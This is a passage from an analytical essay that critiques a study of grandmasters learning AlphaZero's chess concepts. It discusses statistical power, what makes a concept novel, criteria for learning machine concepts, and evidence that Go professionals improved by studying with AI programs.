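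The evidence about any single concept is weaker still. Suppose a grandmaster has a 25% chance of solving each puzzle on some concept, and each phase has four puzzles. If the teaching makes no difference, the score will still improve about 34% of the time. If the teaching raises the chance to 50%, the score will still fail to improve about 34% of the time. For 13 concepts, these assumptions predict the following results on average.

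| | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance in both phases | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 25% chance rising to 50% for every concept | 8.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Observed | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The results are almost exactly what one would expect if every concept had improved by the same amount. The grandmasters may have learned some concepts and not others, but the scores are not evidence of this, and they do not support the claim that people could learn the eight concepts that improved and not the other five. The bishop concept's rise from none right to two right is also weak evidence of learning by itself, because about one concept in 13 would go from none right to two or more even with no learning.

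### Learning the concepts or learning the test

If the grandmasters had learned something about the test as a whole, we would also expect a similar gain on every concept. By the end of Phase 2 they had seen at least 12 of AlphaZero's answers, and their own answers had been right only a quarter of the time, so they could easily have concluded that the natural move was usually wrong.

A grandmaster could improve from Phase 1 to Phase 3 without learning any concepts. For example, a player might narrow each position down to one natural move and two strange ones, one of which is AlphaZero's. The player would get the puzzles wrong in Phase 1 by choosing the natural move, then get half of the puzzles right in Phase 3 by picking between the two strange ones.

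Some of the players' comments suggest general lessons of this kind. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to sacrifice a bishop to attack the king, while AlphaZero made a quiet pawn move to keep its advantage. The grandmaster then called their own decision "too emotional" and AlphaZero's approach completely positional. A player who learned to prefer quiet moves to speculative attacks might do better on puzzles about many concepts.

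Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the teaching may have primed the participants to search for complex and counterintuitive moves in general, which could account for part of the improvement. They reply that top players routinely look for moves that are not obvious, so they are arguably less open to priming than weaker players. Schut adds that all four participants were used to working with chess engines.

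This reply is somewhat persuasive, since Kramnik, for one, is unlikely to have needed reminding that AlphaZero plays strange moves. But a player may know that engines find strange moves without knowing that such moves solve a particular set of puzzles. Before Phase 1, the researchers had said only that the positions could be of many kinds, so Phase 2 gave even an experienced player new information about what to expect.

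The researchers' marking rule is a better defence, because a grandmaster who picked a strange move for a bad reason would get no credit. But a grandmaster primed to take strange moves seriously can often work out why one is good.

Schut also argues that learning to think more like an engine would be useful in itself, since engines play better than people. That is true, but this kind of learning would not show that a person had acquired the specific concept the researchers extracted from AlphaZero.

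A control group could have helped settle the matter. The student networks had one, trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions. Schut says the study had no baseline for measuring improvement on an unseen concept. This omission is more serious because training the student networks on one concept's prototypes also improved their play in random positions. If the same is true of people, some of the grandmasters' gain would have appeared on any set of AlphaZero puzzles.

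### A better trial

The simplest improvement would be to test each grandmaster on more concepts than they study. A player might attempt puzzles on six concepts, study AlphaZero's answers for three of them chosen at random, and then attempt new puzzles on all six. Priming and practice should raise the scores on all six. If the player also learned the concepts they studied, the scores on those three should rise more.

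A control group could study positions from AlphaZero's games that were equally difficult but shared no concept, or positions selected with a meaningless vector. If this group improved just as much, the other players' improvement could be explained without assuming that they had learned any concepts.

Several people should study each concept. Half could start with the puzzles the other half sees at the end, so that an easier set of puzzles would not be mistaken for learning. The person judging the players' reasoning should not know which phase or group an answer came from.

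The trial would also have to be much larger, as Schut and colleagues recognise. If teaching raised the success rate on a single concept from 25% to 50%, researchers would need about 58 puzzles before the teaching and 58 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance threshold. At ten minutes per puzzle, that is over 19 hours of solving for one concept.

Pooling several concepts and players would mean less work for each person, but separating learning from priming requires more data. If players solved 50% of puzzles on the concepts they had studied and 40% on the others, detecting the difference reliably would take about 390 answers for each group of concepts. The grandmasters gave 51 answers in all of Phase 3.

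World champions are unlikely to have that much time. Dozens of ordinary grandmasters could test the method much better, though some of the concepts might be too hard for them. Schut and colleagues note that other players might also need a different kind of teaching.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the teaching could also be improved by giving players more time and letting them try out their own moves to see how AlphaZero responds. The grandmaster who rejected the pawn advance could then have played on from the position after Black's rook move, and perhaps discovered why AlphaZero would let Black keep the extra material.

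## What novelty means and whether learning can confirm it

Even if a larger trial showed conclusively that grandmasters can learn AlphaZero's concepts, we still wouldn't know whether the concepts were new. Claims of novelty are common. For example, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a paper that collects examples of machine discovery, credits game-playing programs with "ideas no human had produced". To judge that claim, we need to know what counts as a new idea and how anyone could establish that no human had produced it.

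### Four senses of "new"

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2004) calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, however many people had it before. An idea is historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is psychologically creative even though Shakespeare had it first.

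A chess concept can be new to one grandmaster or new to the whole chess community. It must be new to the community to belong to M−H, the set of things that only the machine knows.

Ideas also differ in how far they depart from what people already know. Boden describes three ways of being creative. The first is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as cartoonists did when they drew Ken Livingstone, the newt-loving mayor of London, as a newt. The second is to explore an existing style of thought and find something it already allowed, as a driver might turn off the motorway and find a village that was already on the map. The third is to transform the style itself, so that people can think things they previously could not.

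A chess program might combine or weight known ideas in a new way, for example by giving less weight to material and more to space. Or it might rely on a new basic distinction between positions, one that existing concepts do not capture. For example, a player who evaluates positions only by counting the pieces and the available moves could not distinguish two positions that match on both counts, even if one of them has an exposed king. Reweighting the counts would not separate the positions, so the player would need a new concept, king safety.

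This can be put more exactly. If c₁ to cₙ are the concepts people have, a further concept c is a recombination when some rule f gives

c(x) = f(c₁(x), …, cₙ(x)) for every position x

A concept c is a new basic distinction when two positions match on all the existing concepts c₁ to cₙ but differ on c. However, people can already describe any position completely by listing which piece stands on which square. If those descriptions count as concepts, no two different arrangements of the pieces match on all of them, so every concept about the arrangement is a recombination of existing ones. The idea of a new basic distinction is therefore useful only if f, the rule that combines existing concepts into c, has to be simple enough for a person to apply, which makes whether a distinction is new a matter of degree.

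The line between exploring and transforming a conceptual space is also flexible, because it depends on how the space is defined. If the rules of chess define it, AlphaZero can only explore it, since it never makes an illegal move. But Boden defines a conceptual space as a style of thinking that a group shares, and a program that ignored chess players' principles could transform that style.

Most of the novelty that Schut and colleagues describe is recombination. They say that the concept behind the provocative bishop move contains "elements of strategies that are individually known in other contexts", and that their combined use surprised the grandmaster. They also suspect that AlphaZero and people treat different concepts as relevant. Players tend to look for moves that fit the three golden rules they learn for the opening (control the centre, develop the pieces, bring the king to safety),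 which AlphaZero never learned.

The deeper layers of a chess network might be more likely to contain new basic distinctions. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. When they tried to detect six human concepts from its activations, their accuracy fell from as much as 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations".

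But human concepts can fade without new ones replacing them. The network may discard information no longer needed to choose a move, or store it in a form that the detectors miss. AlphaZero also may not follow this pattern, since Schut and colleagues reliably detected strategic themes from the same puzzle collection near the end of its network. However, they compared chosen plans with rejected ones, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

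### The argument from learning

An argument that learning confirms novelty would go like this:

1. The expert fails to find the machine's moves in positions that exemplify a concept.
2. After studying examples, the expert finds the machine's moves in new positions.
3. The best explanation is that the expert has acquired a concept they lacked.
4. The expert stands for human knowledge, so a concept the expert lacked is one that people lacked.
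5. Therefore the concept was new to people.

Schut and colleagues come close to making this argument. One grandmaster solved two more puzzles on a concept after the teaching, which they took to suggest that the concept "was not part of their existing knowledge". They wrote that another grandmaster's gain may have expanded H, the set of human knowledge, with part of M−H. But they had already filtered the concepts with the novelty score, so they did not rely on learning alone.

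### Failing without lacking the concept

The grandmasters solved a quarter of the Phase 1 puzzles with reasoning that the researchers accepted, so some of the ideas were probably already familiar to them.

The experts may often have failed because they could not calculate enough. AlphaZero's answers came from searches of up to 10,000 simulations per position, which no person could match in ten minutes.

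Habit is another possible reason. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, describe the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind and blocks a better one. In one experiment they cite, the effect lowered chess experts' performance by about one standard deviation compared with a control group. Such an expert may know enough to find the better move but still not look for it.

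One of the grandmaster puzzles may be a case of this. White's king stands on b1, and AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to push the b-pawn in front of the king to b4. The grandmaster wanted to advance a pawn on the other side of the board. After seeing AlphaZero's answer, they explained that the queen move stops a black knight from advancing, protects a pawn and supports the later push to b4, which they called "not natural". They evidently understood each part of the plan but had apparently not considered opening the position around their own king.

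A grandmaster may also be playing for a different result. The grandmaster who called AlphaZero's forced draw practically wrong understood the move but preferred to keep some winning chances. The study would count this as a failure even though the grandmaster did not lack a concept.

Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's training never penalised it for winning slowly, whereas people have limited energy and often simplify a good position to finish the game safely. A puzzle whose solution depends on this difference tests a player's priorities more than their knowledge.

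### Succeeding without acquiring it

An expert who improves may have remembered an old idea. The grandmasters studied for an hour, only 15 to 20 minutes per concept, which is plenty of time to recall a familiar concept but very little to learn a new one from scratch.

One grandmaster preferred a bishop sacrifice to AlphaZero's quiet pawn move. After reading the answer, they explained that Black had no way to break through and that White could control two important squares. They judged the move technically strong but "within [the] human perspective". This sounds more like being reminded of a familiar idea than learning a new one.

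Other comments suggest more novelty. In an opening puzzle, a grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's bishop moves "something new" and contrasted it with moving the bishop to the more natural square. But the grandmaster may have meant only that the move was new in that opening, and players often find new opening moves without discovering new concepts.

However, quick learning is not evidence against novelty. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) argues that machines can extend human culture when their strategies are hard for people to discover but easy for them to learn. Many good ideas are like this. A trick that took mathematicians decades to find may take a minute to explain. The grandmasters' improvement is evidence that the concepts were easy to pass on, but novelty depends more on whether people had already discovered them.

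A hint could help distinguish recalling an idea from learning it. Before any teaching, a researcher might tell the player in ordinary chess language to look for a way to provoke a weakness. If the player then solves the puzzles, they already had the idea and only needed a reminder. If the hint makes no difference but four examples do, the examples are more likely to have taught them something.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person can predict where a machine concept applies, including in new chess positions. Predicting this correctly would show more clearly than finding the right move that the person had learned that particular concept. But it would not by itself show that the concept is novel, since a player could also get a perfect score on a concept people already knew.

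### One expert and everyone else

Even if a grandmaster learns a concept that is new to them, other players may already know it. If 30% of top players know a concept, a randomly chosen one will not know it 70% of the time, and four randomly chosen players will all not know it 24% of the time. It would take nine players to bring that chance below 5%. In the study, only one grandmaster saw each concept.

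Novelty is much easier to refute than to confirm. If even one grandmaster finds AlphaZero's moves for the right reasons before any teaching, and does so consistently enough to rule out luck, the concept is not new to people. The puzzles given before the teaching are therefore more useful for judging novelty than those given after it.

What people know also changes, partly because of machines. Schut and colleagues mention that players had already identified patterns in AlphaZero's games by hand, such as its tendency to advance pawns near the edge of the board.

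This kind of learning began long before AlphaZero. Gobet and Sala describe a 2006 game against Vladimir Kramnik in which the program Deep Fritz made a rook manoeuvre that commentators ridiculed, but which turned out to be a clever way of provoking weaknesses near his king. Kramnik later took part in the grandmaster study. So a grandmaster in 2023 may have known ideas that people first got from computers. Even if a machine was the first to discover a concept, people can already know it by the time they are tested on it.

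### What the novelty score measures

The novelty score compares how well AlphaZero's games and human games account for a concept vector, and was meant to avoid relying on anyone's opinion. Schut and colleagues argue that judging novelty from descriptions is too subjective, and their method does not produce descriptions anyway. Almost any complex chess idea is related to a broader familiar one, such as sacrificing material, but it may still be new in how it applies to a particular arrangement of pieces. Any description will also resemble existing ideas because it has to use existing words, while a truly new concept might need a new term.

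These are good reasons not to reject a concept just because it sounds familiar. The score is also the same whoever calculates it. But both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the score compares the network's responses to two collections of positions. It measures what people know only indirectly, through the moves they chose to play.

People know many chess ideas that they rarely use. Every club player knows, for example, that a pawn at the edge of the board can advance. If AlphaZero advances these pawns far more often than people do, the related directions will probably be more prominent in its games, and a concept based on them could easily get a positive score. The score therefore seems to measure what AlphaZero emphasises more than what people don't know. A concept could pass if it only reweights old ideas, or if people know it well but dislike it.

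The score and the grandmasters can both go wrong for the same reason, so one may not catch the other's error. If players know an idea but seldom trust it, it will be rare in human games, and a grandmaster will also tend not to choose it in a puzzle. Both tests would then make the idea look new to people when it isn't.

Researchers could test the score by replacing the human games with games from before 1900 and scoring ideas that players introduced later. One such idea, which became popular in the 1920s, is controlling the centre from a distance instead of occupying it with pawns. If these later ideas scored as new and ideas that nineteenth-century players already used did not, the score would be much more credible.

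### Move 37

The main example of M−H that Schut and colleagues give is AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which is a hard case. AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge, and Envisioning's glossary entry *Move 37* reports that commentators at first assumed the move was a mistake. According to Google Arts & Culture, the move went against all conventional teaching, and AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human player choosing it at one in ten thousand. AlphaGo could make this estimate because, unlike AlphaZero, it had learned partly from human games.

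The figure applies to one move in one position, so it does not measure novelty. More than 300 points on the board were still empty, and if 300 moves each had a chance of one in ten thousand, a human player would choose one of them on about 3% of turns. Most moves that improbable are bad. Move 37 was remarkable because it was also good. Boden compares this kind of surprise to an outsider winning the Derby and regards it as the least interesting kind.

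The idea behind the move may have been partly familiar. Fan Hui, a European champion who was advising AlphaGo's developers, was puzzled for about ten seconds before he saw how the stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Go players call this kind of move a shoulder hit and often play it closer to the edge. On this account, AlphaGo used a familiar idea where players had traditionally undervalued it. That would be a new weighting, possibly for the whole community.

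But AlphaGo may have been responding to something that players' concepts do not capture, and "shoulder hit" may be only the nearest term they had. A single move is consistent with both accounts, so it can't show which is right. Researchers would need to find other positions where AlphaGo used the same idea, then check whether familiar concepts could predict its moves there.

Someone learning from AlphaGo would not be enough to show novelty either. Fan Hui lost five games to it before the match with Lee. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that he said the experience taught him to see things he had not seen before, and that his world ranking rose from 633 to around 300. He probably learned something, but hundreds of higher-ranked players may have known it already.

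### Whether learning is necessary or sufficient

A concept can be novel in any of the four senses without anyone learning it. If someone really acquires the concept, that shows only that it was new to them, since nobody can acquire a concept they already have.

| Kind of novelty | Is learning necessary? | Is learning sufficient? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New to one person | No | Only if the person acquired the concept and did not just recall it | The person fails beforehand, even with plenty of time and a hint |
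| New to the community | No | No | Many experts fail beforehand, and a search of games and books finds no earlier use |
| New combination or weighting | No | No | A description in familiar terms predicts the machine's choices, but people had not combined or weighted the ideas that way |
| New basic distinction | No | No | No simple description in familiar terms predicts the machine's choices |

A concept that an expert learns from a few examples is more likely to be a new combination than a new basic distinction, because the expert probably had most of the parts already. Learning also helps rule out noise, since a meaningless vector could get a high novelty score, but people should not learn anything specific from it. The student networks' improvement is the same kind of evidence and doesn't require a human learner.

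## What counts as having learned a machine concept

Schut and colleagues tested for learning by checking whether the grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves in new puzzles, for reasons the researchers accepted. They could have used a weaker or stronger criterion. The table lists five criteria, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| The learner... | What this shows | How to do it without the concept |
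|---|---|---|
| matches the machine's choices | The learner plays like the machine | Memorise its moves, or just play well |
| recognises the concept in new cases | The learner can tell where it applies | Rely on a familiar feature that often accompanies it |
| solves new problems unaided | The learner can act on it | Calculate the answer, or look for strange moves |
| states the idea | The learner can describe it | Repeat a phrase, or make up a reason afterwards |
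| passes it on | People can learn it without the machine | Pass on a simple rule that happens to work |

The order isn't strict. Many club chess players can explain why it is sometimes worth giving up a piece to expose the enemy king, but can't tell when the sacrifice will work. It is also common to be able to use an idea without being able to explain it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* points out that native speakers produce fluent sentences but struggle to teach the rules they are following.

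### Matching the machine's choices

Go players now choose the same moves as strong programs much more often than they used to. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) describes a comparison of moves from 300 years of human games with those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Agreement rose over the centuries, then climbed steeply from 2017, when such programs became available to the public.

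The earlier rise cannot have come from studying machines, because there were none to study. Human players were getting better, and better players agree more often with a very strong program. A high rate of agreement may therefore reflect general skill rather than anything specific to the machine.

The same problem arises with individual players. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, spends more than ten hours a day studying with AI. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, reports that 37.5% of his moves match the program's suggestion, compared with an average of 28.5%. He may have understood the ideas behind the program's moves or memorised the sequences it plays most often, but the best player in the world would probably match its moves more often than most players anyway.

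### Recognising the concept in new positions

A more specific test is to ask whether a person can predict where a concept applies. *Agentic Interpretability* sets this out formally. If x is an input to the machine, such as a chess position, and y is its output, a machine concept is a function f that assigns a value to them:

c = f(x, y)

The value might be familiar, such as whether the machine refuses to answer a question, or foreign, such as whether neuron 1383 fires. The person studies examples, and the machine might quiz them to find gaps in their understanding. They then guess the value for a new case, and the researchers compare the guess with c.

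Schut and colleagues could have run this test by showing the grandmasters new positions and asking which were prototypes of a concept. They already had a suitable f in the rule they used to pick out a concept's prototypes with its concept vector.

A concept with 900 prototypes among 30,000 positions applies to only 3% of them, so a person who always answered "no" would be right 97% of the time. It would be better to make half the test positions prototypes. A player who was guessing would then get 15 or more out of 20 right only about 2% of the time, while a player who could classify 80% of positions correctly would do so about 80% of the time. The puzzles in the grandmaster study had no clear baseline, because nobody knew how often a player would find AlphaZero's moves without the concept.

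The other half of the positions should be prototypes of different concepts. Otherwise a player could pass by learning to spot positions where AlphaZero does something odd. Using them would also address much of the concern about priming, because a general preference for strange moves would not help a player tell one of AlphaZero's concepts from another.

Players could still do well by using a familiar cue without learning the concept. For example, if a concept concerns exposed kings but most of its prototypes also have the queens on the board, a player could look only for queens. The researchers would need to include positions that have queens or an exposed king, but not both.

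The test also treats the concept vector as the correct answer. If the vector mixes two ideas, a player who has understood one of them perfectly will lose marks for failing to predict the other. For many machine concepts, researchers have no function to check answers against. In those cases, *Agentic Interpretability* instead relies on whether the person achieves some further goal, such as a higher Elo rating, which is a much less specific measure of what they learned.

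### Using an idea and stating it

Recognising a concept is of little use to a chess player who can't find the right move, so it makes sense to test whether players can solve new problems unaided. A person using a chess engine would solve nearly all of the grandmasters' puzzles and learn nothing. But even unaided success is ambiguous, as the grandmaster study illustrates, because players can usually find a good move in more than one way.

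Asking the player to state the idea can help to show which way they took. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, gave this an important place in 1988, when he proposed three criteria for machine learning:

- **Weak:** the program uses data to improve its performance on later data.
- **Strong:** it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches what it has learned to people, who then perform better than they would by studying the data alone.

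AlphaZero easily meets the weak criterion, but it doesn't meet the strong one because it cannot put its knowledge into rules. The grandmaster experiment resembles a test of the ultra-strong criterion without the strong one, but it lacks the comparison that Michie's definition requires, with players who studied the same positions without seeing AlphaZero's answers.

Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues ran human trials of the ultra-strong criterion in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules a person can read. Scientists had been using it for decades. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes work from 1992 that used it to model how variants of the drug trimethoprim bind to an enzyme.

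Muggleton and colleagues taught people relational concepts, which depend on how several things are connected. For example, X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. In the main trial, participants failed to learn the concept from examples, but they could apply the program's rule correctly when they were given it. In another trial, rules were harder to understand if they relied on intermediate concepts with no meaningful name.

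The grandmasters had only examples to learn from, so the first of these results is a reason not to conclude too much from their failures. A learner who can't grasp a concept from eight examples, or eighty, might easily grasp it from one sentence. But nobody has such a sentence for most of AlphaZero's concepts.

A person can follow a written definition line by line, much as a computer would, without seeing what it is for. Using the concept a week later without the definition, or explaining which cases it was meant to separate, would be more convincing evidence that they had learned it.

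Explanations can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021), Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a simple two-player game using rules that a program had learned. Depending on which rules they received, people did significantly better or significantly worse than those who taught themselves.

The researchers explain the difference with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is simple enough for a person to absorb and takes less mental effort to apply than working out the answer directly. A rule outside this window may distract people from a cruder method that would have worked well. A learner may therefore fail after teaching because of the explanation. To check this, researchers need to compare taught learners with self-taught ones, as well as with their own performance before teaching.

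### Passing an idea on

A person who has really learned something from a machine should be able to pass it on to people who never interact with the machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (August 2026).

In one experiment, 1,155 people solved puzzles online for pay. Each puzzle was a network of 12 nodes and 30 links, and each link was worth between −50 and +400 points. Players made ten moves and tried to collect as many points as possible. They could see where a node's links led and what each link was worth only after reaching that node.

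A player who always avoided losses could take at most ten links worth 200 points, for a total of 2,000. The links worth 400 were in a part of the network that players could reach only by accepting three losses of 50. The best possible score was therefore

7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650

The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice puzzles. They had the same limited view of the links as a person and did no explicit planning. They first settled on taking the best immediate reward, as people do, but found the better strategy within about five minutes of training.

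The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, all the players were human. In the other 15, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later players were human.

From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from. Participants knew that some of these players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player solve a puzzle, copied the moves and then tried the same puzzle alone. After four lessons, they solved four new puzzles unaided, and their solutions became the lessons for the next generation.

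Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy of accepting early losses, and four others learned it from that person's line. In each of the 15 mixed populations, at least one person in the generation after the machines learned it. Nine of these populations kept it through every later generation, and the other six lost it.

The mixed populations' advantage shrank over the generations after the machines, from about 405 points in the first generation that learned from others to about 229 points in the last. By then, every participant in these populations had a chain of teachers going back to a machine, mainly because 87% of participants chose to learn from the highest scorer they were offered.

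Nobody could succeed by memorising moves, since each participant faced new puzzles. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of participants also described the strategy, writing that they deliberately accepted losses, compared with almost none in the human-only populations. The next generation never saw these descriptions, so the strategy must have spread through the moves alone. AlphaZero's concepts would have had to reach the grandmasters in the same way.

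The experiment therefore meets the last three criteria in the table, though for a very simple idea, which may have been even simpler than it looks. The researchers kept only networks on which a crude rule, choosing a loss whenever one was available, did at least as well as always taking the best immediate reward. A participant could have matched or beaten that strategy by learning only to "take the losses first", without understanding why it worked.

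The idea wasn't really new to the participants either. It is common knowledge that accepting a loss now can bring a larger gain later, as when a student pays for a course, but the participants didn't think to apply this to the puzzles. In the terms of the previous section, they learned from the machines where to use a familiar idea, much as Go players may have learned from AlphaGo where to use the shoulder hit.

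### Hard to discover and hard to learn

The experiment clearly shows that an idea can be very hard to discover but easy to learn. Brinkmann and colleagues distinguish between discovery difficulty and transmission difficulty. People often assume that the two go together, so that an idea only a superhuman machine could find would be very hard for people to understand.

A computer simulation by the same researchers helps to separate them. Each simulated player makes K attempts at a problem. On each attempt there is a probability q that the player tries the right kind of strategy at all, and if so, a probability d that the attempt succeeds. The chance of discovering the strategy is then

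1 − (1 − qd)^K

The simulated humans each made ten attempts, with only a 1% chance (q) of trying the right kind of strategy each time. If d is also 1%, a human has about a one in a thousand chance of discovering the strategy. A machine that makes 1,000 attempts and has no bias against the strategy, so that q is 50%, discovers it more than 99% of the time. Since d is the same for both, the machine's advantage comes from making more attempts and being less biased against strategies that look bad, not from being cleverer.

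The human participants were reluctant to take a path with three losses. Their odds of doing so were only about 0.3 to 1 compared with random play. None of the 195 people in the first generation found the strategy, whereas about 13% of people in a similar earlier experiment with a different task found the best strategy without help.

Whether a discovery survives depends on how hard it is to pass on. Suppose all eight people in a generation study someone who uses the strategy, and each learns it with probability λ. The generation loses the strategy only if all eight fail, which has a probability of

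(1 − λ)^8

If λ is 50%, the chance that no one in a generation learns the strategy is about 0.4%. If λ is 5%, the chance is 66%, and the strategy will probably be gone within a generation or two. So a group can preserve a strategy that half its members fail to learn, but not one that nearly everyone fails to learn. In the full simulation, adding machines greatly increased the use of strategies that were hard to discover, but it had little lasting effect when those strategies were also hard to pass on.

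The researchers encountered both kinds of difficulty while designing the experiment. In pilot studies, people discovered the simpler strategies themselves, so the machines had nothing to teach them. Other strategies required long, precise sequences of moves, and participants couldn't learn them well enough to pass them on. The researchers had to look for a compromise when choosing the final puzzle, and they note that people may learn lasting strategies from machines only within a fairly narrow range of conditions.

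People did not learn the machine strategies in the failed pilots. This shows that a strategy can be too hard to pass on in a short online task, but not that people couldn't learn it. Participants in the main experiment typically finished in under 14 minutes and earned about €3, whereas a pianist practises for months to learn long and precise sequences of movements.

The AlphaZero researchers used the novelty score to look for concepts that people had not discovered, and the student networks to look for concepts that were easy to pass on, at least between versions of AlphaZero.

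### What Go players learned from machines

Professional Go players have studied with superhuman programs since 2017, with their careers at stake, and their games are on record. This provides a much larger test of human learning than any laboratory could.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020. For each move, they used a program to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with the program's preferred move. The average difference was 3.5 percentage points.

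It hardly changed after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, although players discussed AlphaGo's games intensely. It fell markedly after October 2017, when the open-source program Leela Zero came out. Players could see only the moves AlphaGo had played, whereas Leela Zero also showed them the alternatives it had evaluated, the chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation of the game.

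The researchers conclude that players learned from the program's reasoning, not its actions. They may be right, but players could also ask Leela Zero about any position as often as they liked, and the improvement could have come from this constant feedback. Either explanation supports Schut and colleagues' suggestion that grandmasters might learn more if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero.

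South Korea's compulsory military service provided a comparison group, because male professional Go players had little or no access to Go programs during their 18 to 24 months of service. Players with access improved after Leela Zero's release, while those in the military showed no clear improvement.

That is good evidence that the programs mattered, but besides lacking the software, soldiers had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, and they could play in a tournament at most once a month. With so few games, a modest improvement among them would have been hard to detect.

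*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, covering the first 60 moves of each game. Decision quality was fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games at an earlier move.

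The typical gain was about 0.6 percentage points per move. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player, argues that data like these point to a minimal effect on human performance. "Minimal" seems too strong, because each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains would add up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved. But the blogger has a point, since the program that estimated these gains assumes near-perfect play from then on, and the advantage would count for less between two people who will both make mistakes later.

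The researchers link the improvement to novel moves. They count a move as novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence nobody had played before. Such moves used to be about 0.6 points worse than other moves, but after 2016 they were only about 0.1 points worse. Because there is only one per game, or one in 60 of the moves studied, novel moves account directly for only about 3% of the total improvement, and the rest came from better play on the other moves.

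### Concepts or memorised moves

Players could have improved by memorising what the programs do. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways in the 2023 paper.

The researchers used a program called KataGo to judge moves, and first removed every move that matched its top choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves also improved, which would not be expected if players had only memorised KataGo's top choices. However, players may have memorised the preferences of a different program, or a second choice that was almost as good.

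By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so players can't have memorised the whole board. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose, as did the quality of moves made just after an opponent had departed from the program's choice, when a memorised sequence should no longer have helped.

These tests make it very unlikely that players were repeating whole games from memory, but they could still have memorised shorter sequences. Go players learn standard sequences for the corners of the board, called joseki, so a whole-board position can be new even when each corner follows a sequence the player knows by heart. Players also study how to punish departures from a joseki, and programs are ideal for this because they can supply a good reply to any mistake.

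There is strong evidence that professionals memorised corner sequences. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, examined the first eight moves in a corner in 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The sequence that became most popular after the programs arrived had almost never appeared before, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The four most common sequences had made up 8% to 13% of the total for years, but their share rose to 37%.

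The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all the shares, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Its reciprocal is the number of equally popular sequences that would produce the same concentration, so the change was equivalent to players choosing among 20 sequences instead of 200. Players also spent less time on these opening moves and more on the later parts of the game, as we would expect if they had prepared the openings at home.

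The strongest players changed their play the most. In 2021, the ten leading sequences made up 67% of the sequences played by the top tenth of professionals and 53% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players understand the programs' recommendations better. But stronger players may simply prepare more thoroughly, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the popularity of a sequence.

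Memorising and understanding can also go together. A player who has memorised a joseki still has to know when it suits the rest of the board and what to do when it ends. The gains in later moves suggest that players learned some of this. But in the 2021 study, players improved mainly in each player's first 50 moves, with no apparent improvement from the 51st to the 140th. If they had learned broad new principles, we might expect them to play better in the middle of the game too, unless precise calculation matters so much there that principles make little difference.

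The changes look smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, mainly through the first two moves. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. No new families of openings appeared, whereas players in the early twentieth century had invented many. Two moves are too few to reveal most concepts, but the result suggests players were refining openings they already had.

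Elite chess players may have learned ideas from machines without playing measurably better. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, compared over 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with an engine's choices. They found no clear improvement among the top 20 players after neural-network engines arrived. Yet in 2019 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style".

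Both could be true. Top chess players had been studying with superhuman engines since the mid-2000s, so they had less left to gain than Go players did. The researchers also excluded the first ten moves of each game, where players could most easily have used the engines' new ideas. And a player can adopt a new idea that is about as good as the one it replaces, which would not show up in a test that measures only whether moves improve.

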